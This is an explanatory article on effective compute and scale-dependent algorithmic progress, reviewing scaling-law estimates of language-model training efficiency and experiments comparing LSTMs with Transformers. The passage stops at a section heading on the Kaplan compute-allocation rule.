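# Scale-dependent algorithmic progress and effective compute in 2030

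## What is effective compute, and how can an efficiency gain depend on scale?

The effective compute of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations that an older, named method would need to produce an equally good model. It depends on both the number of operations in the run and the efficiency of the training method. Forecasters use it because both have improved AI models at the same time. Developers have paid for larger and larger training runs, while researchers have found architectures, training procedures and data that get more out of each operation. These efficiency gains are usually called algorithmic progress, even when they come from better data.

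*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that some algorithmic changes seem to help large training runs far more than small ones. Most forecasts instead treat efficiency as a multiplier that rises over time and applies equally to training runs of all sizes.

### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run that produces a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in when the model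 processes a token. The other four come from the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. Chinchilla, the model trained to test the theory in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this estimate took about 5.9×10^23 FLOP.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

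Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a power law as training compute grows, provided that the developer spends the compute well. Their formula had no floor, though they remarked that the curve must flatten out somewhere before zero. A common later form puts the floor in:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A sets the height of the curve, and α is the scaling exponent, which determines how fast loss falls as compute grows. E is the loss that no model can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text. Most sentences could continue in several reasonable ways, and even a perfect predictor cannot know which one the writer chose. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calls E the irreducible loss and the loss above it the reducible loss. E depends on the text, so it differs between datasets.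 Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives 1.69, while Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9.

Gundlach and colleagues rewrite the Hoffmann fit in terms of compute alone, as about L = 1.69 + (C / 5.4×10^19)^(−0.154). The second term is the reducible loss, the part that training can affect. It is 1 at 5.4×10^19 FLOP, 0.70 with ten times the compute, and 0.49 with a hundred times, so a developer has to multiply compute by about a hundred to halve it. Because lowering the loss takes so much more compute, a method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute saves a great deal of hardware.

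Subtracting E and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

On logarithmic axes, the line has slope −α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, and warns that the slope can differ between experimental regimes. This warning applies whenever someone extends a line beyond the runs used to fit it.

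### One multiplier, or a function of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the term compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. For a model trained with compute C, they measure how much the technique improves performance on a test, then estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves performance on that test as much as multiplying the training compute by five would.

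That is a single number, and it applies to the scale at which it was measured. Davidson and colleagues noted that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps bigger models more, but they did not try to quantify such effects. They took each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique.

Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function. They define the gain f(C) so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C, wherever the comparison makes sense. The single number is the value of f at one chosen C. If f is constant, the gain is scale-invariant, and one measurement at any scale is enough. Otherwise the gain is scale-dependent, and finding f takes tests at many scales, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out.

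If a run uses K FLOP with a new method, and the reference algorithm (the older method used for comparison) would need C FLOP to match it, then the run's effective compute is C. This equals K multiplied by the efficiency gain, C/K.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, fell by a factor of 25. The paper multiplied the two to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This estimate was meant to express what it would have taken to scale up the 2012 models to 2018 capabilities with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

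The factor of 25 was measured at a 2012 level of accuracy, but the calculation applied it to the very large training runs of 2018. Hernandez and Brown thought it was probably too low for that purpose and called the estimate speculative. Using any single factor assumes that a gain measured at one scale holds at another. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges that this assumption can fail. In its example, an innovation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two for a model with 10^5 parameters and by a factor of ten for one with 10^15.

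Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes another way the product can mislead. Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model reaches a given capability with much less compute of its own, so the measured gain is large. But the technique requires a larger model that already exists, so a developer at the frontier cannot use it to get the same multiplier when trying to surpass the best model available.

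### A parallel shift and a steeper line

When loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, each training method is a line that slopes down to the right. The gain is the horizontal gap between two lines at the same loss, which shows how many times more compute the old method needs to reach that loss. If the new line is the old one shifted left, the multiplier is the same everywhere, because equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens to the right and the multiplier grows with compute.

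The following numbers are invented, to show the difference.

| FLOP with the old method | Gain, parallel shift | FLOP with the new method | Gain, steeper line | FLOP with the new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 | 3 | 3.3×10^19 | 3 | 3.3×10^19 |
| 10^22 | 3 | 3.3×10^21 | 9.5 | 1.1×10^21 |
| 10^24 | 3 | 3.3×10^23 | 30 | 3.3×10^22 |

A researcher who compared the methods only in the top row would find a gain of 3 and could not tell which case applied.

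The algebra is short. Let the old method follow E + A·C^(−α) and the new one E + B·C^(−β), with the same floor because the text is the same. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and f is constant. If β is larger than α, f grows as a power of C. The steeper line in the table corresponds to, for example, an old exponent of 0.075 and a new one of 0.10. With these exponents, the gain changes by a factor of only 1.8 over a tenfold range of compute, but by a factor of ten over a ten-thousandfold range. Extrapolating the line magnifies small errors in a measured exponent in the same way.

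Extending the steeper line to the left is also instructive. The gain falls to 1 at about 1.2×10^18 FLOP, and below that the new method does worse than the old. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, allow for this in their definitions. They call an advance compute-dependent if it brings little benefit, or even harm, at a baseline level of compute and a large benefit with more, and compute-independent if the gains are similar at both levels. They add that the benefit can emerge gradually, with no single threshold. (A gain can also shrink with scale, if the new line is the shallower one, and real curves may bend.)

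The input to f(C) is the compute of the *old* method. If a developer trains with the new method, on the steeper line, and uses 10^24 FLOP, the effective compute is the C for which C/f(C) equals 10^24. This is about 9.3×10^25 FLOP, a gain of 93. Applying the gain of 30 from the bottom row would give 3×10^25, which is wrong because that row describes a new-method run of only 3.3×10^22 FLOP. With a parallel shift the mistake is harmless, because the gain is 3 at every scale. When the gain depends on scale, readers need to know which method's compute a reported gain refers to.

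### Using an algorithm and finding one

"Algorithmic progress depends on compute" can mean two things, and people often run them together.

Saying that an efficiency gain depends on scale can mean that a known algorithm saves more compute in a larger training run. This is a claim about the shape of f, and researchers can test it by training models with the old and new methods at several scales.

It can also mean that finding better algorithms, and checking that they work, takes more experiment compute. Experiment compute is the FLOP that a developer uses for trial runs and research, apart from the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list its uses, including running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that the developer never releases. Training compute excludes all of this.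 Hernandez and Brown also excluded it and listed this as a limitation, since an automated search for a better architecture can reduce the compute needed for the final run while increasing the total used in development.

Whether an advance's benefits depend on scale is a separate question from how much experimentation it takes to find. A new optimiser might save a third of the compute at every scale and still have taken thousands of trial runs to find. Sanderson and colleagues stress that "compute-dependent" refers to the scale at which an advance's benefits appear, and that researchers may well first identify such an advance in small experiments.

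Still, the two are connected. On the steeper line above, a laboratory that can run only small trials would see a threefold gain, or a loss, and might drop an idea that would give a 30-fold gain in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such algorithms harder to discover as well as less useful. Forethought similarly argues that as experiments get larger, a strongly scale-dependent algorithm outperforms even a well-tuned rival by an obvious margin, so finding it takes less skill. These arguments make the discovery claim more plausible but don't establish it, because researchers can train several small models, fit a line and notice that the slope has changed, if the small runs are informative enough.

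This distinction matters when a developer's research budget and final training runs grow at different rates. If the budget rises but the final runs stop growing, the developer can still look for new algorithms, but it loses the extra gain from algorithms whose advantage increases with scale. A developer with a flat research budget and growing final runs may find few new algorithms, yet get increasing gains from the ones it already has.

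### Why steady growth hides the difference

With the steeper line, if the largest runs using the new method grow at a steady pace from 3.3×10^19 to 3.3×10^22 FLOP over eight years, training compute rises a thousandfold. The gain over the old method rises from 3 to 30, and effective compute rises from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP.

One forecaster believes that efficiency improves with time, and observes that the gain has grown by a third every year. Another believes that the gain depends on the size of the run. Both can match the gain in all eight years, because time and compute rose together. Nobody in this example discovered anything during those years, yet the first forecaster has recorded steady algorithmic progress.

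If the runs then stay at 3.3×10^22 FLOP for another eight years, extrapolating the trend in time gives a gain of 300 and an effective compute of 10^25. On the scale-dependent view, the gain stays at 30 and effective compute at 10^24 unless someone finds a better method. If the runs had instead grown faster than before, the scale-dependent view would give the higher figure.

In forecasts of 2030, it also makes little difference which view a forecaster holds if the largest training runs keep growing at their past pace. It may matter a great deal if energy, chip supply or regulation slows them. The scale-dependent view does not by itself imply that progress stops when the runs stop growing, since researchers may still find new algorithms at the sizes they can still run. Forethought argues that adopting this view could lower or raise a forecast of progress at constant compute. The forecast could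 be lower because the view implies that less of the past progress would have happened without larger runs. But if larger runs open up algorithms that were useless before, the record at small scales is a poor guide to how many remain to be found, which could justify a higher forecast.

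## How fast has training efficiency improved, and what do the estimates assume?

Many forecasts assume that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, multiplies yearly growth of 1.5× in computing power per dollar, 2.5× in spending and 3× in efficiency, and rounds the result down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates efficiency growth at roughly 2× to 6× a year, based on a 2024 study.

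*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the historical starting point for estimates of training efficiency, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance in predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, which forecasters usually round to 3×.

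### A scaling law with the date added

Hernandez and Brown measured progress by retraining image classifiers until they reached a fixed accuracy. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed that this method's estimate of the pace could vary about tenfold, depending on whether the target accuracy was easy or difficult to reach. They instead fitted a statistical model to published results and found that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this approach to language models.

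"Algorithmic progress in language models" compiles results for more than 400 language models on three standard text datasets: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The analysis needed each model's loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data, all of which were available for 231 models. It used at most three models from any one paper, because results from the same paper may be correlated, which could make the estimates look more certain than they are.

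Their equation starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, in a form that keeps parameters and data apart:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and the third is the loss that comes from having too little data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the calendar year Y, starting from a reference year Y₀:

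N_eff = N·exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A 2020 model therefore counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than a 2015 model with the same N and D. In the equation, the date alone represents every improvement in architecture, training procedure and data quality, and the two growth rates are the same for every developer, scale and year.

The fit gives an exponent of 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data. The logarithm of the loss term for parameters falls by 0.004 a year, and that of the term for data falls by 0.036. Dividing each reduction by its exponent gives the yearly growth in natural logarithms, which is about 0.06 for effective parameters and 0.90 for effective data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add up to 0.96 a year, and effective compute doubles every 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled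 data, the median doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the total. Neither yearly reduction differs significantly from zero on its own, and in the resampled fits a high value for one usually goes with a low value for the other.

The estimate also depends on the choice of equation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants and compared how well each predicted the loss of a language model left out of the fit. The ten best variants gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The conference version of the paper, published later in 2024, has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to efficiency gains of between 1.5× and 64× per year.

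As a check, they looked directly at how much less compute later models needed to match three earlier ones. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher.

Ho and colleagues projected their trend from 2014 to 2023 and calculated that better methods had improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. That gain would take ten years if the compute required halved every 8.4 months, but they used the slightly faster rate from the ten best equations. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

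Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000-fold gain literally. No comparison between models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also noted that the value of an innovation can depend on scale. They calculated that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and data cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, but by a factor of 4 for PaLM, a far larger Google model. Older architectures can also be more efficient at small scales than the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They therefore saw no compelling evidence that a developer could use modern methods to train an extremely small model that matches a very large older one.

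### Estimates from benchmark scores

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later estimates are based on scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, so they also include some of the gains from post-training, which teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that training efficiency improved about 6× a year. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale because models soon get nearly everything right on any single test, making it of little use for measuring long-run progress. They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test.

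They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k·log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Within each family, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. With k fixed at this value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. This means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

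Small changes in k have a large effect, because k divides the exponent. The LLaMA family alone gives 5× a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4× and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. Each family contains only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different, and they reported several other ways of making the estimate:

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k from LLaMA families, trend among most capable models (main estimate) | 6× | 1× to 50× |
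| k from LLaMA families, trend among most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, trend among most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| k from all models, trend among most efficient models | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The estimates that take k from all models are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so this method attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from algorithms. Direct comparison can produce an absurd rate when it relies on a single pair of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12,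 or about 244 million.

The main method treats k as a constant while b improves, so it can only produce an estimate that is the same at every scale. The resulting 6× is therefore not evidence against a scale-dependent gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms might also raise k, in which case compute requirements could fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They had too few frontier models at widely different scales to test this, and presented their results assuming scale independence.

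Aaron Scher found faster progress with a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more was about 60-fold. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold reduction in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

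These figures describe catching up, or how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Later developers know that the capability is possible and can use distillation. Neither helps a developer trying to go beyond the best existing model, so progress at the frontier may be slower.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the result. According to Shah, their developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so a later model could look like a large advance just by being trained competently. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong, but still thought this was a large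 change from removing two models, and preferred the median.

Shah also doubted the method because its results varied so much between capability levels, from about 2× a year at one to 30,000× at another. The two still forecast similar savings for the next year, roughly 13-fold and 20-fold. Catch-up progress well above 3× seems likely for this period, though the 60× figure depends heavily on how Scher weighted the levels.

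In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the Rosetta Stone papers, surveyed these estimates for Epoch AI. Across the studies, the error bars on pre-training progress ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. One reason to believe the rate was at least several times a year was that different methods all pointed to it. Another was that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Given how scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models, this implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

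But Ho also found the 10× figure hard to reconcile with what developers had changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year implies nearly a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. Their architectures don't look different enough to explain that. Ho suggested that better data and gains that grow with scale account for much of the rest.

Several other figures are close to 3× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running models that reach a given test score. Among open models, and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimates algorithmic progress at around 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate alongside the eight-month halving time and a 2025 guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats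 the training and running-cost estimates as agreeing and uses both to set its baseline.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the cost of training a model is separate from the cost of running it. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which may take more training compute. Estimates also depend on what researchers hold fixed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports a gain of only about 1.6× a year with the training data and model size unchanged.

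### When developers choose how much to scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' equation gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this can badly distort the estimated rate of progress. Some developers have better algorithms than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, for example in smaller experiments.

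In a hypothetical example, company A is always four times as efficient as company B, which makes up for this by using sixteen times as much data. Both companies double their efficiency and quadruple their data each year.

| Company and year | Training data | Efficiency | Effective data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, year 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B, year 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| A, year 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| B, year 2 | 64 | 2 | 128 |

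Suppose every fourfold increase in effective data improves a model by one step. An analyst knows each model's quality, data use and release date, but not its efficiency. In both years, B's model is one step better than A's and used sixteen times the data, so the analyst concludes that a one-step improvement requires sixteen times the data, when it actually requires four times the effective data.

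Each company's model improves by a step and a half between the two years. The analyst attributes half a step to the fourfold increase in data and the remaining full step to a year of algorithmic progress. If a fourfold increase in data gives half a step, a full step is equivalent to a sixteenfold increase, but efficiency actually only doubled. If A had been the company using sixteen times as much data, the analyst would have found no progress by the same reasoning.

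Whitfill proved the general version under mild conditions, provided the relationship between efficiency and data is not too strongly negative. The estimated rate of progress is too high if the more efficient developers use less data than others at the same time, and too low if they use more.

Either could be true. Whitfill noted that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms. But if Anthropic's algorithms were good enough to beat xAI's best model with a modest amount of data, Anthropic would have little reason to use more. Shah similarly assumes, in his objection about Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, that their developers used extra compute to make up for weaker algorithms.

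Whitfill found one hint that this bias makes the estimated rate of progress too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, and so rule out the bias, give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. Calculating the rate involves dividing by this exponent, so as a first pass the logarithmic growth rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting it would lower the fitted gain in data efficiency from about 2.5× a year to 1.1×. Ho later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

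The factor of nine is only a rough upper guess. Whitfill stressed that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the gap to the limited range of compute in their data. Whitfill also simulated the problem with the real dataset sizes and publication dates but invented differences in efficiency. When the true growth rate was 45% a year, the estimated rate was 93% if efficiency and data had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% if the correlation was +0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much efficiency varies between developers, which nobody has measured.

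Researchers can avoid the bias by running experiments in which they assign the algorithm and the amount of compute themselves. The Rosetta Stone paper partly avoids this bias by estimating k within families that share a recipe.

### Time and compute rose together

Even if all developers had the same algorithms in any given year, steady growth in the largest training runs would still hide whether efficiency grew with time or with scale. If these runs start at K₀ FLOP and grow by a factor of g each year, they use K = K₀·g^t after t years. The time-based view gives a gain of r^t, where r is the yearly improvement. The scale-dependent view gives (K/K₀)^s, which equals g^(s·t). The two are identical in every year if

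s = ln r / ln g

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1× a year for the training compute of notable models. At that rate, if r is 3, then s is 0.78. On a log-log plot of loss against compute, the new method's line would then be 1.78 times as steep as the reference algorithm's.

Mixtures of the two views fit just as well. Efficiency could grow by 1.73× a year at every scale, and also with the 0.39th power of compute. All three accounts agree on the largest run in every year, but they disagree about smaller runs that use the same up-to-date methods:

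| Account of the gain | Largest run after ten years | Run with a thousandth of that compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× a year at every scale | 59,000 | 59,000 |
| 0.78th power of compute | 59,000 | 270 |
| 1.73× a year and 0.39th power of compute | 59,000 | 4,000 |

To choose between them, an analyst needs data on small recent models or on large models trained with old methods. More record-sized runs that stay on trend would not help. Large models trained with old methods hardly exist, because early developers did not have the compute. Small recent models are common, but distillation inflates the measured gain for many of them.

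Developers' choice of algorithms strengthens the link between efficiency and scale. Erdil and Besiroglu observed in 2022 that using algorithms that scale well becomes more important as training runs grow, even if those algorithms do worse than older designs on small models. An algorithm may therefore spread because runs have become large enough to benefit from it, in which case when it is adopted depends partly on the growth of compute.

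Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' dataset includes small models, and they used it to look for changing exponents. An equation in which all progress came from exponents that changed with the date predicted left-out models about as badly as equations with no progress. An equation that allowed both changing exponents and a scale-independent yearly gain predicted as well as their preferred equation, and nearly all of its progress came from the yearly gain. A third equation, which gave transformers their own exponents, did slightly worse than the preferred one. They concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed very little to progress.

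This is evidence for the time-based view, but the data were poorly suited to the test. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that within this range they could hardly distinguish Kaplan and colleagues' exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues' much larger one using their equation, so a change from one to the other could easily go undetected. They also listed as a limitation that compute increased as algorithms improved. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models with old and new methods at several scales.

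## What did the experiments on old and new language models find?

Gundlach and colleagues found that in small training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, their newest language model design was only about eight times as efficient as their oldest. The gap widened as they added compute, and they extrapolated that it would reach a factor of several thousand at the scale of 2023 training runs. Most of that larger gap comes from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

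A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. At each step, learned gates control what enters and leaves the memory. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, connects each token directly to the earlier tokens in the passage through a mechanism called attention. During training, it can process all the tokens of a passage at once, while an LSTM must process them in order.

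### Three designs, trained small

The LSTM in the experiments is a plain one-layer version that a developer could have built in 2012. The "Modern" Transformer has components common today. The "Retro" Transformer goes back to older choices for the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), the normalisation (a rescaling of the numbers inside the network that keeps training stable), the way of marking each token's position, and the schedule for shrinking the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters).

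The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. Chinchilla is more than 2,000 times as large as the largest of these models. The Transformers and LSTMs were all trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 graphics chips.

To compare designs fairly, the researchers needed the lowest loss each design can reach at each level of compute. They trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before reaching its best point. They then fitted the power law L = E + A·C^(−α) to the lower edge of all the loss curves, with E fixed at 1.9.

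A badly chosen learning rate can make a good design look inefficient, so Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each design at each of eleven model widths in short trial runs. They then fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with model size. They also checked that their LSTM was not needlessly weak. Most of its settings come from a strong recipe that Melis and colleagues published in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues left out the recipe's dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5 in a test at one model size. Adding a second layer made the LSTM worse at every scale and gave it a shallower slope.

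### Most newer components help a little

The first experiments were ablations, in which the researchers swapped out one component of a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer at a time. They measured how much more compute each altered version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A model with that loss is very weak, typically assigning the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

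| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Normalising before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Training with the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

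Other researchers have measured some of these improvements. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from rotary encoding at 1.7×, and Biderman and colleagues at 1.1× to 1.3×. Gundlach and colleagues suspect the gain depends on passage length, since rotary encoding was meant for contexts longer than 128 tokens. They also noticed that papers introducing an improvement tend to report larger gains than later papers that use it as one baseline among several.

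Forecasters often multiply such gains together. For the changes that separate the Retro from the Modern Transformer, multiplying gives 3.55×, but the Modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro. From the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, multiplying gives 21.7×, but the actual gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation on a modern network to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. The ablation can therefore exaggerate a component's contribution.

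It is unclear exactly how badly multiplication fails, because the measured gains depend on the method. The fitted lines give 1.33× for the Transformer components and 7.9× for the whole step from the LSTM. When the researchers read the compute off individual training curves instead, they got 2.7× and 5.9×. Since 2.7× is not very far below 3.55×, most of the shortfall for the Transformer components depends on how the gain is measured. For the whole step from the LSTM, both methods give gains far below 21.7×.

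Either way, the gains are small. Even with rough allowances from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), the total at this scale is about 76×, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× for roughly the same period. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, 76× is about 1.5× a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach, reports a similar rate of 1.6× a year at fixed data and model size.

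### The Transformer's lead grows with compute

Scaling experiments gave a different picture from the ablations, because the lines for the LSTM and the Transformers have different slopes.

| Design | Scaling exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700× |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400× |
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000× |

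The last column is calculated from the exponent α, since halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. All three exponents are well below the 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for Transformers, but that study used different text and a different tokenizer. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) is a closer comparison because it used the same tokenizer and slightly different data. Its exponents range from 0.092 to 0.106, which includes the Modern Transformer's 0.093.

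To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Modern Transformer. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted slope implies that the Transformer needs roughly thirty times as much compute to reach this lower loss as to reach 5.3. Extending the fitted lines to the training compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77. With these exponents, the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

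The Retro and Modern Transformers have nearly the same slope, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the changes between them are scale-invariant. They did not run scaling experiments on each component, so one component could make the line steeper while another makes it shallower. The small gap between 0.089 and 0.093 would also double the Modern Transformer's advantage over the Retro one across the seven orders of magnitude between these experiments and the runs of 2023. That is still tiny compared with the effect of replacing the LSTM.

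Earlier evidence was mixed on whether changing the architecture can alter the slope. According to Gundlach and colleagues' survey, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. But Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in how translation models improved with more data, even when the models combined LSTM and Transformer parts. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes improvements in the constant as more common than improvements in the exponent. It lists the Transformer among the exceptions and attributes its advantage in slope over the LSTM to its use of long contexts.

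If the Transformer's advantage comes from handling long contexts, the experiments could understate that advantage on longer text, because they used passages of only 128 tokens. On the other hand, the LSTM's error signal travelled back through only 32 tokens during training, which may have kept the LSTM from learning longer connections.

The result also applies only to this particular LSTM, and other recurrent networks may do better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) studies a modern descendant of the LSTM whose compute use grows only in proportion to the length of the text. When trained with the best balance of size and data, these models perform about as well as Transformers of the same size, and a given compute budget can train a larger xLSTM. A developer who had never heard of attention might therefore have found another way to improve on the LSTM's shallow slope.

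### Why the Kaplan rule costs more in larger runs

The second scale-dependent gain comes from a correction to advice about how to allocate compute. Gundlach and colleagues derived this gain from published equations and did not train any models for it.

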